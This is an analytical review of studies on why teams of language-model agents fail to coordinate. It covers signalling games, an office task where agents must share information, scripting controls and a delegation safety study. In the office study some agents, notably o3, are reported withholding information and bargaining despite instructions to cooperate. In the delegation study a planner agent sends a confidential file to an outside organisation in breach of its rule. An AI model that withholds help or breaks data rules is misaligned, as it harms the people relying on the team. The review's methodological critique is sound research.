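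Hayler and colleagues also tested text agents, which read the rules and choose one move at a time. Self-play for a text agent means two separate calls to the same model, one as Alice and one as Bob, and the two calls may not use the same code. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 10.00 in self-play as a code agent and −0.75 as a text agent. A self-play score is hard to interpret unless the experimenter says which kind of agent produced it.

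Text agents from different developers also scored well below 5 when paired. In one failed episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention. In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9. Each pairing played only five games, so its score is very uncertain, but Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice.

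### Nine games, nine coordination problems

Cat and Dog tests whether agents fall back on a safe move when they share no convention. Hayler and colleagues chose other games to test other parts of coordination, such as deciding who goes first. The table gives the failure rates of text agents, each paired with a copy of itself, over 100 episodes for single-turn games and 50 for longer ones.

| Game | What the players have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
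|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Use the safe move when there is no shared code | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Build a code over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | Do the same when Alice can't see which signal her button shows Bob | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Find the only code that earns full marks | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Choose between a safe move and two equally good codes | 21% | 20% |
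| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Decide who gives way | 0% | 2% |
| Permuted Levers | Find the same lever without a common numbering | 2% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Meet on one of many equally good cells | 34% | 22% |

A score threshold defines failure in each game, so no judge is needed to detect it. The average score would miss some of these failures. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, a safe pair earns 8 every time. GPT-5.2 earned 10 in most episodes and 0 in one out of five, yet its average of 7.88 was almost as high as the safe pair's.

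Some games have a stricter threshold for failure than others. In Permuted Levers, a pair fails only if it never matches in ten rounds, so its 2 per cent failure rate doesn't mean the agents played well. They averaged 6.1 and 7.2 matches. Hayler and colleagues describe failure rates as high in all nine games except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. Grok failed two episodes in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where they call the rate high, and one in Permuted Levers, where the rate is treated as acceptable.

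The Matrix Game has no best answer for strangers, so a failure may be bad luck. Success depends on both players finding the same cell obvious, which is why Hayler and colleagues left the game out of their main analysis.

### Estimating a policy from 100 prompts

A reward of −10 shows that Bob guessed wrong but not why. To find out how each model plays, Hayler and colleagues paused the Cat and Dog game at one point, sent the model the same prompt 100 times, and counted how often it chose each move.

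Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, as Alice, consistently turned the light on, whichever animal they saw. This fault differs from using an incompatible code because a light that is always on carries no information. Bob could do no better than chance even if he knew Alice's habits perfectly. Both faults produce the same score, so telling them apart requires the counts for both animals.

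Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the best answer. They removed the wall as Alice and quit as Bob when they saw only a light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not find it, although it has roughly 70 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B. Newer models don't necessarily do better either. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 to 11 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the experimenters allowed.

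The reasoning setting can change the result substantially. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort, but did so in 13 per cent of cases at medium effort and 74 per cent at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26 to 49 per cent. Hayler and colleagues report that two smaller models showed the opposite trend, with scores falling as reasoning increased. The evidence is reasonable for GPT-5 mini, which dropped from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at the three settings, but the standard errors were about 1, so these scores don't show a trend.

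### The same payoffs in different words

If an agent works out its move from the payoffs, rewording the game should not change that move. Hayler and colleagues tested this by replacing "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light and, separately, by translating the whole description into German.

The wording affected the results. With red and blue lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B quit more often as Alice, and even more often in German. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and GPT-5 mini sent uninformative signals in both versions. Hayler and colleagues conclude that wording influences the models arbitrarily.

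That conclusion is too strong for the GPT models. The best answer depends on p, and labels can change p. "On" and "off" suggest a code more than red and blue do, since people might associate "on" with whichever animal comes first or seems more alarming. If Alice thinks that 80 per cent of partners would understand "on", she should signal. If the new labels lower her estimate to 50 per cent, she should remove the wall instead. The GPT models moved in that direction.

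Whatever Bob thinks the light means, removing the wall earns 5 and quitting earns 1, so no belief about codes justifies Qwen3-14B's choice to quit. Quitting would be better only if Bob often failed to name an animal in plain sight. If he always guesses, he would have to be wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Qwen3-14B gave the best answer in the original wording, but it probably had not worked that answer out reliably from the payoffs.

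The theory behind these games assumes that the options have no labels. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ten levers, in which two strangers earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Strangers who choose at random among the nine match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, so both should pull the 0.9 lever. Learners trained in self-play pull a lever worth 1 and then fail to match when paired with others. But if one of the nine is painted red, strangers may well both choose it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) makes the absence of labels part of the problem's definition. Language models receive the game as text, so their options always have labels.

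In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, one of Hayler and colleagues' games, the labels made the cautious answer wrong. The safe move earns 8, while either of two equally good signalling codes could earn 10. Nearly all the code agents paired A with card 1 and C with card 2, following alphabetical and numerical order, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 together. Matching labels by order failed in Cat and Dog because the programs ordered "on" and "off" differently. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so "on" meant cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. If every program signalled and guessed, the cross-model average of −0.51 corresponds to a p of about 0.47. Removing the wall was therefore the right choice with these partners, but confirming that required cross-play. Alphabetical order would also fail between agents that read the game in different languages, because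 *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Labels can also lead agents to choose a lower payoff. In another game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest, and a different lever was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the option with the higher payoff across games of this type.

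### One failure with more than one cause

Even in a game this small, a wrong move does not identify the fault in the agent's reasoning. Hayler and colleagues concede that Cat and Dog cannot separate two explanations for why Alice wrongly signals. She may reason poorly about her partner, for instance by overestimating how likely Bob is to read the light as she does. Or she may never notice that the players have no shared convention, and treat her own code as if it were one of the rules.

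The transcripts suggest a third possibility, that Alice signals to avoid a certain loss. The agents were strongly averse to losing 5, even though Bob's correct guess would more than make up for it. An Alice with this aversion would signal even if she understood Bob perfectly and knew that no convention existed.

In one test, they told each model that its partner was an identical copy, so a model with a stable idea of the natural code could signal and earn 10. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent, as if it had a code to rely on, but it turned the light on for both animals, so the signal didn't distinguish them. Not knowing the partner's identity is therefore not the whole problem, though the test doesn't identify which step of the reasoning failed.

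They also tested a remedy called a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that developers could give to all their agents. It rules out any action that relies on a signalling code when another code would work equally well. With this text in the prompt, the four models in the later test scored 5 in all 80 games. Worked examples from three other games helped much less. The models can apparently spot an arbitrary code when prompted to look for one, which fits the idea that they normally fail to notice the problem. But the definition also includes an instruction to avoid such actions, which an agent can follow without thinking about its partner.

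The ten-round version of the game suggests that the definition gave agents a rule without improving their understanding of when a code is safe. In this version, agents can remove the wall once or twice, learn each other's code and signal from then on. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 points out of 100 without the definition and 50.00 with it, which is what a pair gets by removing the wall in every round. GPT-5.2 fell from 82.71 to 50.00.

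Separating the causes would take more conditions. An experimenter could state in the prompt that half of all partners read the light each way. If Alice still signalled, it would not be because she had overlooked the missing convention. To test for aversion to the loss, the experimenter could also present removing the wall as a single reward of 5, with no separate cost. Varying both would give a factorial design with four cells. Asking Alice to predict Bob's guess in each cell would measure her reasoning about him more directly than her move does.

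### Hanabi and the word "necessary"

Hayler and colleagues checked whether the same failures appear in a harder game, a version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a maximum score of 9. Players give hints about each other's cards from a limited supply, and a single wrong play ends the game with a score of zero. Text agents scored well below the 7.7 points that a specially trained learning method achieves.

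Most of the failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1" to get GPT-5.2 to play a newly drawn red 1. The hint also marked an older yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played a yellow 1. Many human players follow a convention of never marking useless cards. GPT-5.2 relied on it and played the older card, which lost the game.

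This looks like the failure in Cat and Dog, but the evidence for a common cause comes from reading transcripts, which has the same weaknesses here as in MAST. The coordination-friendly definition removed the failure from Cat and Dog but did not improve the text agents' scores in Hanabi. This suggests that the causes differ, though the definition may instead be too blunt for Hanabi, which is hard to play well without some conventions.

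Hayler and colleagues claim that good performance in their small games is "necessary but not sufficient" for coordination in the real world. "Not sufficient" is easy to accept, since real tasks also require abilities such as planning and memory. "Necessary" means that no agent can fail the small games and still coordinate well in practice. To establish this, one has to look for agents that fail the small game but succeed at the larger task, and find none. Finding agents that fail at both is not enough.

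Hayler and colleagues' own data include a result close to a counterexample. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 53 per cent of single rounds of Cat and Dog, yet scored near the maximum when the same kind of game lasted ten rounds. Repetition let the agents correct a mismatch, and many real partners can do the same or ask each other. In the simplified version of Hanabi, smaller models did worse. In a benchmark of the full game by Ramesh and colleagues, which Hayler and colleagues cite, cross-play scores rose with model strength. Both results are hard to reconcile with Cat and Dog, where Qwen3-14B beat a far larger model from the same family.

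The claim is safer for situations that share the game's restrictions. If strangers get one attempt, cannot talk and face a large penalty for a mismatch, an agent that risks using a private code will do badly for the same reason as in Cat and Dog. The games don't show how many real deployments have all of these features.

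## Scripting one side of an exchange to separate inability from unwillingness

In the gate-code example, an experimenter could test for refusal by having a script send the request, so that the site manager only has to reply. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, applied the same idea to teams of ten agents. They had a program take over one half of the agents' communication, then the other half, and used the two scores to judge whether a team failed because its agents couldn't do the work or wouldn't share information. This method, called component scripting, assumes that the agents' other behavior stays the same when the program takes over. That assumption looks wrong for two of the eight models in the study.

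### An office where helping is free

All ten agents in a team run on the same model, and an episode lasts 20 rounds. The environment contains 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with its own set. Every agent has two open tasks, each requiring four pieces drawn at random from the 100. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit any task for which it has all four. A new task replaces each finished one.

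Messages are free and unlimited, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for helping. It can send a false value, which halves what the recipient earns from a task that uses that value. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the system's overall revenue. An obedient agent should therefore send whatever others ask for, while a purely selfish one has no reason to send or to refuse. In Kanchi's pipeline environment, by contrast, an agent could benefit from harming its peer.

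The eight models all date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Yadav and colleagues ran each condition five times. The ± figures below are their 95 per cent confidence intervals.

### A ceiling of about 200 tasks

The reference policy asks every listed holder for every missing piece, sends whatever others ask for and submits a task as soon as it can. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so each task takes two rounds:

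10 agents × 2 tasks × 20/2 = 200 tasks.

A scripted team playing this way finished 204 ± 2.3 tasks. The few extra tasks come from the copies that agents accumulate. After 20 tasks, an agent holds about 60 of the 100 pieces, so it occasionally gets a new task that it can submit without asking anyone.

A team could do much better than 204. If all agents sent everything they had to everyone in round 1, each could submit both its tasks in every later round, for a total of 380 (10 × 2 × 19). The prompt discourages this by stating that agents must request information to get it. Yadav and colleagues therefore report percentages of what a good request-and-reply team achieves, rather than of the maximum possible score.

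Even for such a team, 204 may be too high a standard, because the order of play is redrawn at random each round. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a piece after he has moved. Bob replies in the next round, but if Alice moves before him in that round, she can't submit until the round after. This happens to one request in four (½ × ½). If a task depends on three or four different holders, at least one reply will be late about half the time. An average task then takes about 2.5 rounds, and the total drops to 10 × 2 × 20/2.5 = 160. The script's 204 suggests that its replies arrive immediately.

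The models' scores fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished between 161 and 165 tasks in all four conditions in which agents wrote both their requests and their replies. The best score by any other team in these conditions was 166.4, by DeepSeek-R1 with an explicit protocol in its prompt. Gemini's baseline score, 78.9 per cent of the ceiling, may be close to perfect play under the real turn order. This is a conjecture, because Yadav and colleagues describe the script as following the same timing and rules as the models. Testing a scripted team that replies only on its own turns would settle the question.

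A reference policy should have the same limits as the agents it is compared with. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark of agents that manage stock, the scripted player receives the same observations as the model and has no access to the hidden state. Otherwise, a gap between them could come from the model's missing information rather than its decisions. *STOCKTAKE* discloses that the script still has one advantage, since it uses the exact probabilities behind the market's changes, while the models have only a description in words.

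Comparing a model with a fair reference policy can show that a poor score is not the model's fault. *Alpha* (2026) tested a language model on robot manipulation, mostly with deliberate faults. The model succeeded in 33 of 60 episodes, and a scripted planner succeeded in the same 33.

### Scripting the requests, then the replies

With scripted requests, a program asks each round for the information every agent is missing, and the model decides whether to answer. Yadav and colleagues call any shortfall a cooperation failure, because they attribute it to agents withholding, delaying or falsifying information. With scripted replies, a program truthfully answers every request, and the model decides what to ask for and when to submit. They call a shortfall here a competence failure. The table gives scores as percentages of the 204-task ceiling. The last column is the product of the two scripted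 scores, which is used later as a check.

| Model | Baseline | Scripted requests | Scripted replies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 14.4 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 53.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 88.4 |
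| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 22.1 |

The method works well for o3. Its agents can evidently ask for information and submit tasks, because they reached 94.9 per cent once a program answered their requests. Having a program make the requests instead did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the reverse pattern, with agents that send pieces when asked but are poor at asking or submitting.

"Cooperation failure" is too narrow a label for the failures that remain when a program sends the requests. To reply, an agent has to notice the request among its other messages, find the piece, copy the value and address the reply correctly. Scripted replies remove all this work, so a willing but careless agent could get the same scores as o3. Agents also still have to submit their own tasks when a program sends the requests. Failures at that step probably explain much of GPT-4.1-mini's 30.1 per cent,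 since its agents reached no more than 14.4 per cent of the ceiling even when answers were guaranteed.

Scripting can also improve a score for reasons unrelated to the suspected fault. If the program sends its requests before anyone moves, every holder can reply within the same round, and no task loses a round to the turn order. That alone could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 161 tasks to 202, even if its own requests were flawless. *OrchestraBench* (2026) found a similar side effect when it replaced the component that passes work between agents with a language model. Errors spread much less far, but the new component had also received the trusted correct value from the previous step. *OrchestraBench* credits most of the improvement to that value rather than to the model's ability to spot errors.

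### Why o3-mini did worse with less to do

o3-mini's team finished 102.8 ± 17.3 tasks at baseline and 35.0 ± 13.5 when a program sent its requests. According to the main results, its agents had truthfully answered 94.6 per cent of requests at baseline. Such a team should do very well when a program does its asking.

Nearly every task needs pieces from other agents, so o3-mini's agents could not have reached half the ceiling at baseline if they had habitually withheld pieces. Either they started to withhold when the program took over, or something else caused the low score, which Yadav and colleagues treat as direct evidence of withholding.

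The last column of the table gives a rough check on the method. If asking and replying contribute independently, a team with imperfect askers and imperfect repliers should score about the product of the two scripted scores. For six of the eight models, the baseline is within ten percentage points of the product. The baseline is about twice the product for GPT-5-mini and about three times the product for o3-mini. For those two models, scripting the requests seems to have changed how the agents did the rest of their work, and the appendix gives some idea of what changed.

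| | o3-mini, baseline | o3-mini, scripted requests | GPT-5-mini, baseline | GPT-5-mini, scripted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 102.8 | 35.0 | 78.7 | 38.0 |
| Messages per task | 4.4 | 23.3 | 10.6 | 21.5 |
| Requests answered | 94.6% | 76.5% | 45.4% | 65.0% |
| Ready tasks submitted | 95.4% | 60.7% | 95.1% | 70.5% |

The evidence that message load lowered the scores is weak. Multiplying tasks by messages per task gives about 450 messages per run for o3-mini at baseline and 815 with scripted requests. For GPT-5-mini, the total hardly changed (about 835 and 815), yet its score also fell by half. The extra messages may be a result of the failure, because the program repeats its requests every round until the pieces arrive. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long collaborative tasks, reports that 26 per cent of GPT-5-mini's actions in failed tasks were chat. This too may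 be a result of failure, since agents that are stuck have more reason to talk.

The drop in o3-mini's answers is too small to explain why the team finished only 35 tasks. If each request had a 76.5 per cent chance of an answer in each round, independently of the others, collecting four pieces would take 1.9 rounds on average instead of one, and the team would still finish roughly 135 tasks. Either the same requests repeatedly went unanswered, or something else caused the shortfall. Withholding is an even weaker explanation for GPT-5-mini's result, because its agents answered a larger share of requests but finished fewer tasks.

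Both models also submitted a smaller share of the tasks that were ready, which is the best evidence that the program changed something besides sharing. Perhaps agents that write their own requests keep better track of their tasks. Another possible explanation is that agents share only in exchange for something. In the sample messages that Yadav and colleagues print, agents often offer a piece in return for the one they want, and the program's requests may contain no such offer. Agents that expect a trade would then answer another agent and ignore the program. This would still be a failure to cooperate, but only when they are offered nothing in return. Adding an offer to the program's requests and changing nothing else would test this explanation.

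A low response rate doesn't prove that agents refused requests, since it may reflect repeated requests or several requests for the same piece. With scripted replies, the program answers everything, yet the recorded rate was 74.0 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 73.4 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The reference policy, which never refuses, scored 85 per cent in runs with 20 agents. The appendix also gives two baseline response rates for o3-mini, 94.6 and 70.5 per cent, next to the same task total of 102.8 ± 17.3. If the lower rate is right, o3-mini's agents were never exceptionally helpful and the program did not make them less so, but the fall in the score would still need explaining.

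The reported submission rate also doesn't match its definition. Yadav and colleagues define it as the share of ready tasks, those for which the agent holds all four pieces, that the agent submits. A team has only 20 open tasks at a time, and each stays open until someone submits it, so at most 20 ready tasks can be left at the end. o3 submitted 34.4 tasks on average, so its rate should be at least 34.4/54.4, or 63 per cent, but the reported rate is 44.6 per cent. The figure must include something else, perhaps rejected submissions or rounds of delay. It still suggests trouble with submitting, but it can't be used to calculate how many tasks were lost that way.

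A change in this measure also made a small decline look like a large one. Yadav and colleagues report that o3-mini's submission rate fell from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent when they doubled the number of agents from ten to twenty. But the 46.8 per cent is the team's 187 tasks divided by the new ceiling of 400, and the same calculation for ten agents gives 50.4 per cent. Relative to the ceiling, o3-mini's team did almost as well with twenty agents as with ten.

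Results from episodes of different lengths cast more doubt on unwillingness as a fixed trait. In ten-round episodes, GPT-5-mini's agents answered 100 per cent of requests and finished 65.8 tasks, about two-thirds of the ceiling. In 20-round episodes, they answered 55.4 per cent of requests and finished only 75.2 tasks. Agents unwilling to share would presumably hold back from the start, so these figures better fit a cause that builds up during the episode, such as a long message history or a record of past trades. DeepSeek-R1's results complicate this explanation, because it did badly at 20 rounds but well at 10 and 30.

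### What the agents wrote about sharing

To find out whether agents withheld information deliberately, Yadav and colleagues examined 8,807 "private thoughts", short explanations that the prompt requires agents to write with their actions. They searched for phrases that suggest explicit withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first, and called these hard defection. They did not count phrases such as "wait for response", which may be innocent.

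Hard defection appeared in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. o3 also used market terms such as "trade" and "bargaining position" 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the rules do not require agents to trade. Together with o3's scripted scores, these figures make deliberate withholding a plausible explanation for much of its failure. The search is crude, though, and counts the word "leverage" as bargaining even when an agent only plans to leverage the directory.

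Some deliberate withholding may be both strategic and based on a misunderstanding, although Yadav and colleagues conclude that the failures are strategic choices and not misunderstandings. One o3 agent wrote that it would wait for replies "before sending any information so I can retain what I need", but senders keep their copies, so it would have retained the information anyway. The paper's example prompt tells agents to "transfer" information and does not mention that they keep it. An agent that believes it is giving away its only copy may be trying to protect the team's output, or at least its own, and a sentence in the prompt explaining that senders keep their copies might be enough to make it share.

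The thoughts of o3-mini show almost no sign of a decision to withhold. Only 0.1 per cent contained hard defection, although the runs averaged just 27.2 tasks and so included plenty of failure. These can't be the baseline runs, which averaged 102.8 tasks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either o3-mini withheld without writing about it, or it failed for other reasons. Both o3 and o3-mini are diagnosed as "cooperation-limited", but only o3's reasoning supports that diagnosis.

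### Remedies as evidence about causes

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The explicit protocol was an instruction to request everything needed, send what others requested and submit as soon as possible. The bonus was $1,000 for each piece an agent shared, a tenth of what a finished task earns. Hiding peer revenues meant removing the board that showed every agent's earnings. The table shows tasks finished under each remedy.

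| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
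| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |

The results don't match the diagnosis well, although Yadav and colleagues take the protocol's success as support for it. The protocol was meant for agents that don't know how to carry out the goal, yet GPT-5-mini gained the most in relative terms despite having scored 95.3 per cent on competence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose competence score was 25.6, gained only a fifth. The protocol also includes an instruction to send information, so it treats both kinds of failure at once. The results do show that many agents could do far better with the same tools and payoffs, which rules out a fixed lack of ability for models such as DeepSeek-R1.

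DeepSeek-R1's gain also came with fewer messages, down from 10.3 to 3.4 per task, while its response rate rose only from 52.0 to 56.9 per cent. The protocol may have helped by stopping pointless requests or prompting agents to submit sooner, rather than by making them more willing to help.

The bonus comes closest to a test of motive. It nearly tripled o3's output without changing the difficulty of the task, so o3 must have been able to do much more than it did. This doesn't show that o3 had been withholding information because sharing paid nothing, since announcing a bonus also draws attention to sharing and signals that the designers want it. An obedient agent would also have a new reason to share if it counted the bonus as part of the system's revenue. The protocol raised o3's output by 83 per cent without offering money, so part of the bonus's effect may have come from mentioning the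 action, as listing an action did in Kanchi's study. Although the bonus was for sending information, o3's response rate rose only from 60.1 to 68.6 per cent while its submission measure rose from 44.6 to 77.4, so the bonus seems to have improved something other than sending. Offering a bonus for an irrelevant action, such as reading the directory, would show how much the mention of money alone changes behaviour.

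Hiding peer revenues tested for rivalry, since a board that ranks agents by income might make them compete even when told to cooperate. Without the board, GPT-4.1-mini's output doubled and o3-mini's rose by 29 per cent, which is hard to explain if these agents only lacked skill. But the treatment also removed the public system messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier thoughts, and the shorter prompt could have helped a weak model regardless of rivalry. Claude Sonnet 4's output dropped from 132.0 ± 9.6 to 112.2 ± 21.9. Yadav and colleagues suggest that strong cooperators rely on the board to coordinate, but the intervals overlap, so the drop may be noise.

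When a treatment has several parts, even researchers who know the system well can misjudge which part causes the effect. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) translated an agent's environment into Chinese. The researchers had predicted that the translated error messages would cause most of the harm, but when they translated one component at a time, the tool descriptions caused the most and the error messages the least. The English baseline came from an earlier batch, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. The equivalent test for rivalry would be to remove only the revenue board.

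Training can also improve a team without clearly reducing the failure it was supposed to fix. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that task scores rose after training and that agents disclosed more private information on the HiddenBench benchmark. But when transcripts from several benchmarks were labelled with MAST, information withholding barely changed, from 18.5 per cent before training to 18.7 after. Ignoring other agents' input fell from 26.3 to 22.8 per cent. The higher scores could come as much from better use of information as from more sharing.

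A remedy can work by compensating for a fault it doesn't remove. Larger print helps a short-sighted reader even when nothing was wrong with the original print. To support a particular cause, a remedy should change the step it was aimed at, leave the other steps unchanged, and give no benefit to agents that lack the fault. The bonus meets the third condition for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already sharing and gained nothing. It fails the second for o3, because submission also changed.

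### Later studies with finer steps

No one seems to have directly replicated this experiment with newer models. The closest later study, *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 32 tasks. It gave one agent a whole problem, then split the same problem between two copies of the model, and measured how much the score dropped. From descriptions of failed conversations, Sun and colleagues identified four steps at which pairs go wrong: the agents state facts that neither has seen, don't ask each other for missing facts, don't combine the two halves, and accept an answer without recomputing it.

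They wrote one prompt instruction for each step. Together, the four instructions recovered a substantial part of the lost score. They then left out one instruction at a time and found that the omission that mattered most differed between types of task. Removing instructions individually is more informative than testing the protocol only as a whole, because it shows which instruction a team depends on when it has the others.

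Sun and colleagues also argue that such a simple fix would not work on failures of reasoning. But an instruction to recompute the partner's answer makes the model reason more, which could correct a reasoning error, so the fix's success doesn't rule one out. The solo scores are better evidence for their view that the pairs' failures did not come from reasoning, since the same models could solve the problems when they had all the facts.

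*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) separately measures whether an agent acquires information that only its partner needs, whether it passes the information on, and whether the partner uses it. The agent has to pay for the information, so a refusal to help may be selfish, which it can't be in Yadav and colleagues' office environment, where helping is free. Measuring each step separately would also have shown where o3-mini's tasks got stuck.

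Sometimes the cause is an instruction in the prompt rather than inability or unwillingness. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared store for intermediate results. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. With GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs. When the experimenters deleted the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", they did so in 1 of 50. A second version, built independently from a written description, gave the same two results.

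In the logs, all the agents looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but without the instruction they did not look again after their partner had written to it. The drop from 50 to 1 could easily be mistaken for a loss of interest in other agents' results. Abrahamsson and colleagues also ran a condition with the partner's value already in the store, which amounts to scripting the partner's half of the exchange and removing the wait. All four models they tested this way retrieved the value.

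## Showing that the interaction causes the failure

An agent in a team can fail for reasons unrelated to the team. In the office environment of Yadav and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only a quarter of the ceiling even when a program answered all its requests, so it might have done just as badly alone.

In the strict sense, a multi-agent failure is one that depends on the presence, number, messages or identity of other agents. Let F be the failure, O these facts about the other agents, and C everything else, including the model, task, information, tools and compute. The failure is multi-agent if its probability differs between two settings of O while C stays the same:

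P(F | O = o₁, C) ≠ P(F | O = o₂, C).

Keeping C the same is the difficult part, because adding an agent usually lengthens the prompts, uses more tokens and changes who knows what.

Suppose the site manager in the gate-code example refuses to send the code. The experimenter can give one agent both jobs, so that it has the code in its notes and fills in the order form itself. If that agent also leaves the code out, perhaps because it treats gate codes as secrets, the refusal doesn't depend on the dispatcher. Further controls change one fact about the other agents at a time.

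| Control | What the experimenter changes | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the information and tools | Removes the other agents | The model can't do the task, or would fail alone |
| Scripted partner | Fixes what the partner sends | The partner's own mistakes caused the failure |
| Same message from a different source | Changes only the named sender | The content matters and the sender doesn't |
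| Different group sizes | Adds or removes agents | Having any partner matters, but not how many |
| Equal information and compute | Changes only the team's structure | One team knew more or had more tokens to think with |

If a single agent succeeds where the team fails, dividing the task caused the failure. The reason could be the work of passing facts between agents or something more social, such as deference. Scripting one side of the exchange helps to separate these explanations.

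The effect of group size is easy to misjudge if the agents' access to information changes too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares debating teams that answer the same questions but differ in one factor. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, while giving the agents a search tool cut failures from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that require combining several facts. If a large team with the tool were compared with a small team without it, the tool's effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of team size.

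### Three roles and one acting agent

A study designed around several agents may produce data on only one. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests how rules and software guards affect delegation. A planning agent at an organisation called Alpha has a confidential file and a task that needs a specialist. It can delegate the task to a specialist at Alpha or, for a higher reward, to one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only after approval or, in some scenarios, after authorised removal of sensitive content.

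With no restriction in the prompt and no guard, the planner broke the file's original rule in 46 of 384 episodes. With a detailed written rule, it did so in none. But when the planner delegates to a capable specialist, the environment marks the task complete and ends the episode without running the specialist's model.

This matters most for a 576-episode test in which X assigned different models to the three roles in eight combinations. Only the planner's model generated actions, so the test does not measure how mixed teams perform. If two combinations have the same planner but different specialists, any difference in their results must be noise, unless the prompt names the specialists' models. X acknowledges this and interprets the test as measuring sensitivity to the planner's identity.

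The study's violation counts are still valid for planners, because sending a confidential file to the wrong organisation is a violation whatever the recipient does next. The counts don't show whether a specialist would have refused the file, asked about approval or passed it on, or whether mixed teams are safer than uniform ones. The completion rates, as high as 95.6 per cent, also rest on the assumption that every capable specialist does its job.

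These violations are probably not multi-agent failures in the strict sense. They require an outside recipient, but it need not be an agent. To test this, an experimenter could replace Beta's specialist with an ordinary software service that offers the same reward under the same rule. If the planner sent the file equally often, the presence of another agent would not explain the violations.

In Resource Commons, a separate experiment by X, four agents' requests jointly determine how a shared resource is divided. Telling agents the numerical value of a cap changed what they requested, although the cap was the same. This comparison varies what agents know about a rule. To test whether they respond to one another, an experimenter could replace three of the four agents with scripted requests and vary those requests.

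Researchers could catch the problem in any study of this kind by counting the agents in the log that acted after receiving something from another agent. In the delegation episodes, the count is zero.

### Auditors who exist only in the prompt

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people in a group to do less because each expects someone else to act. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, notably in bystanders to emergencies. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) looks for this tendency in language models.

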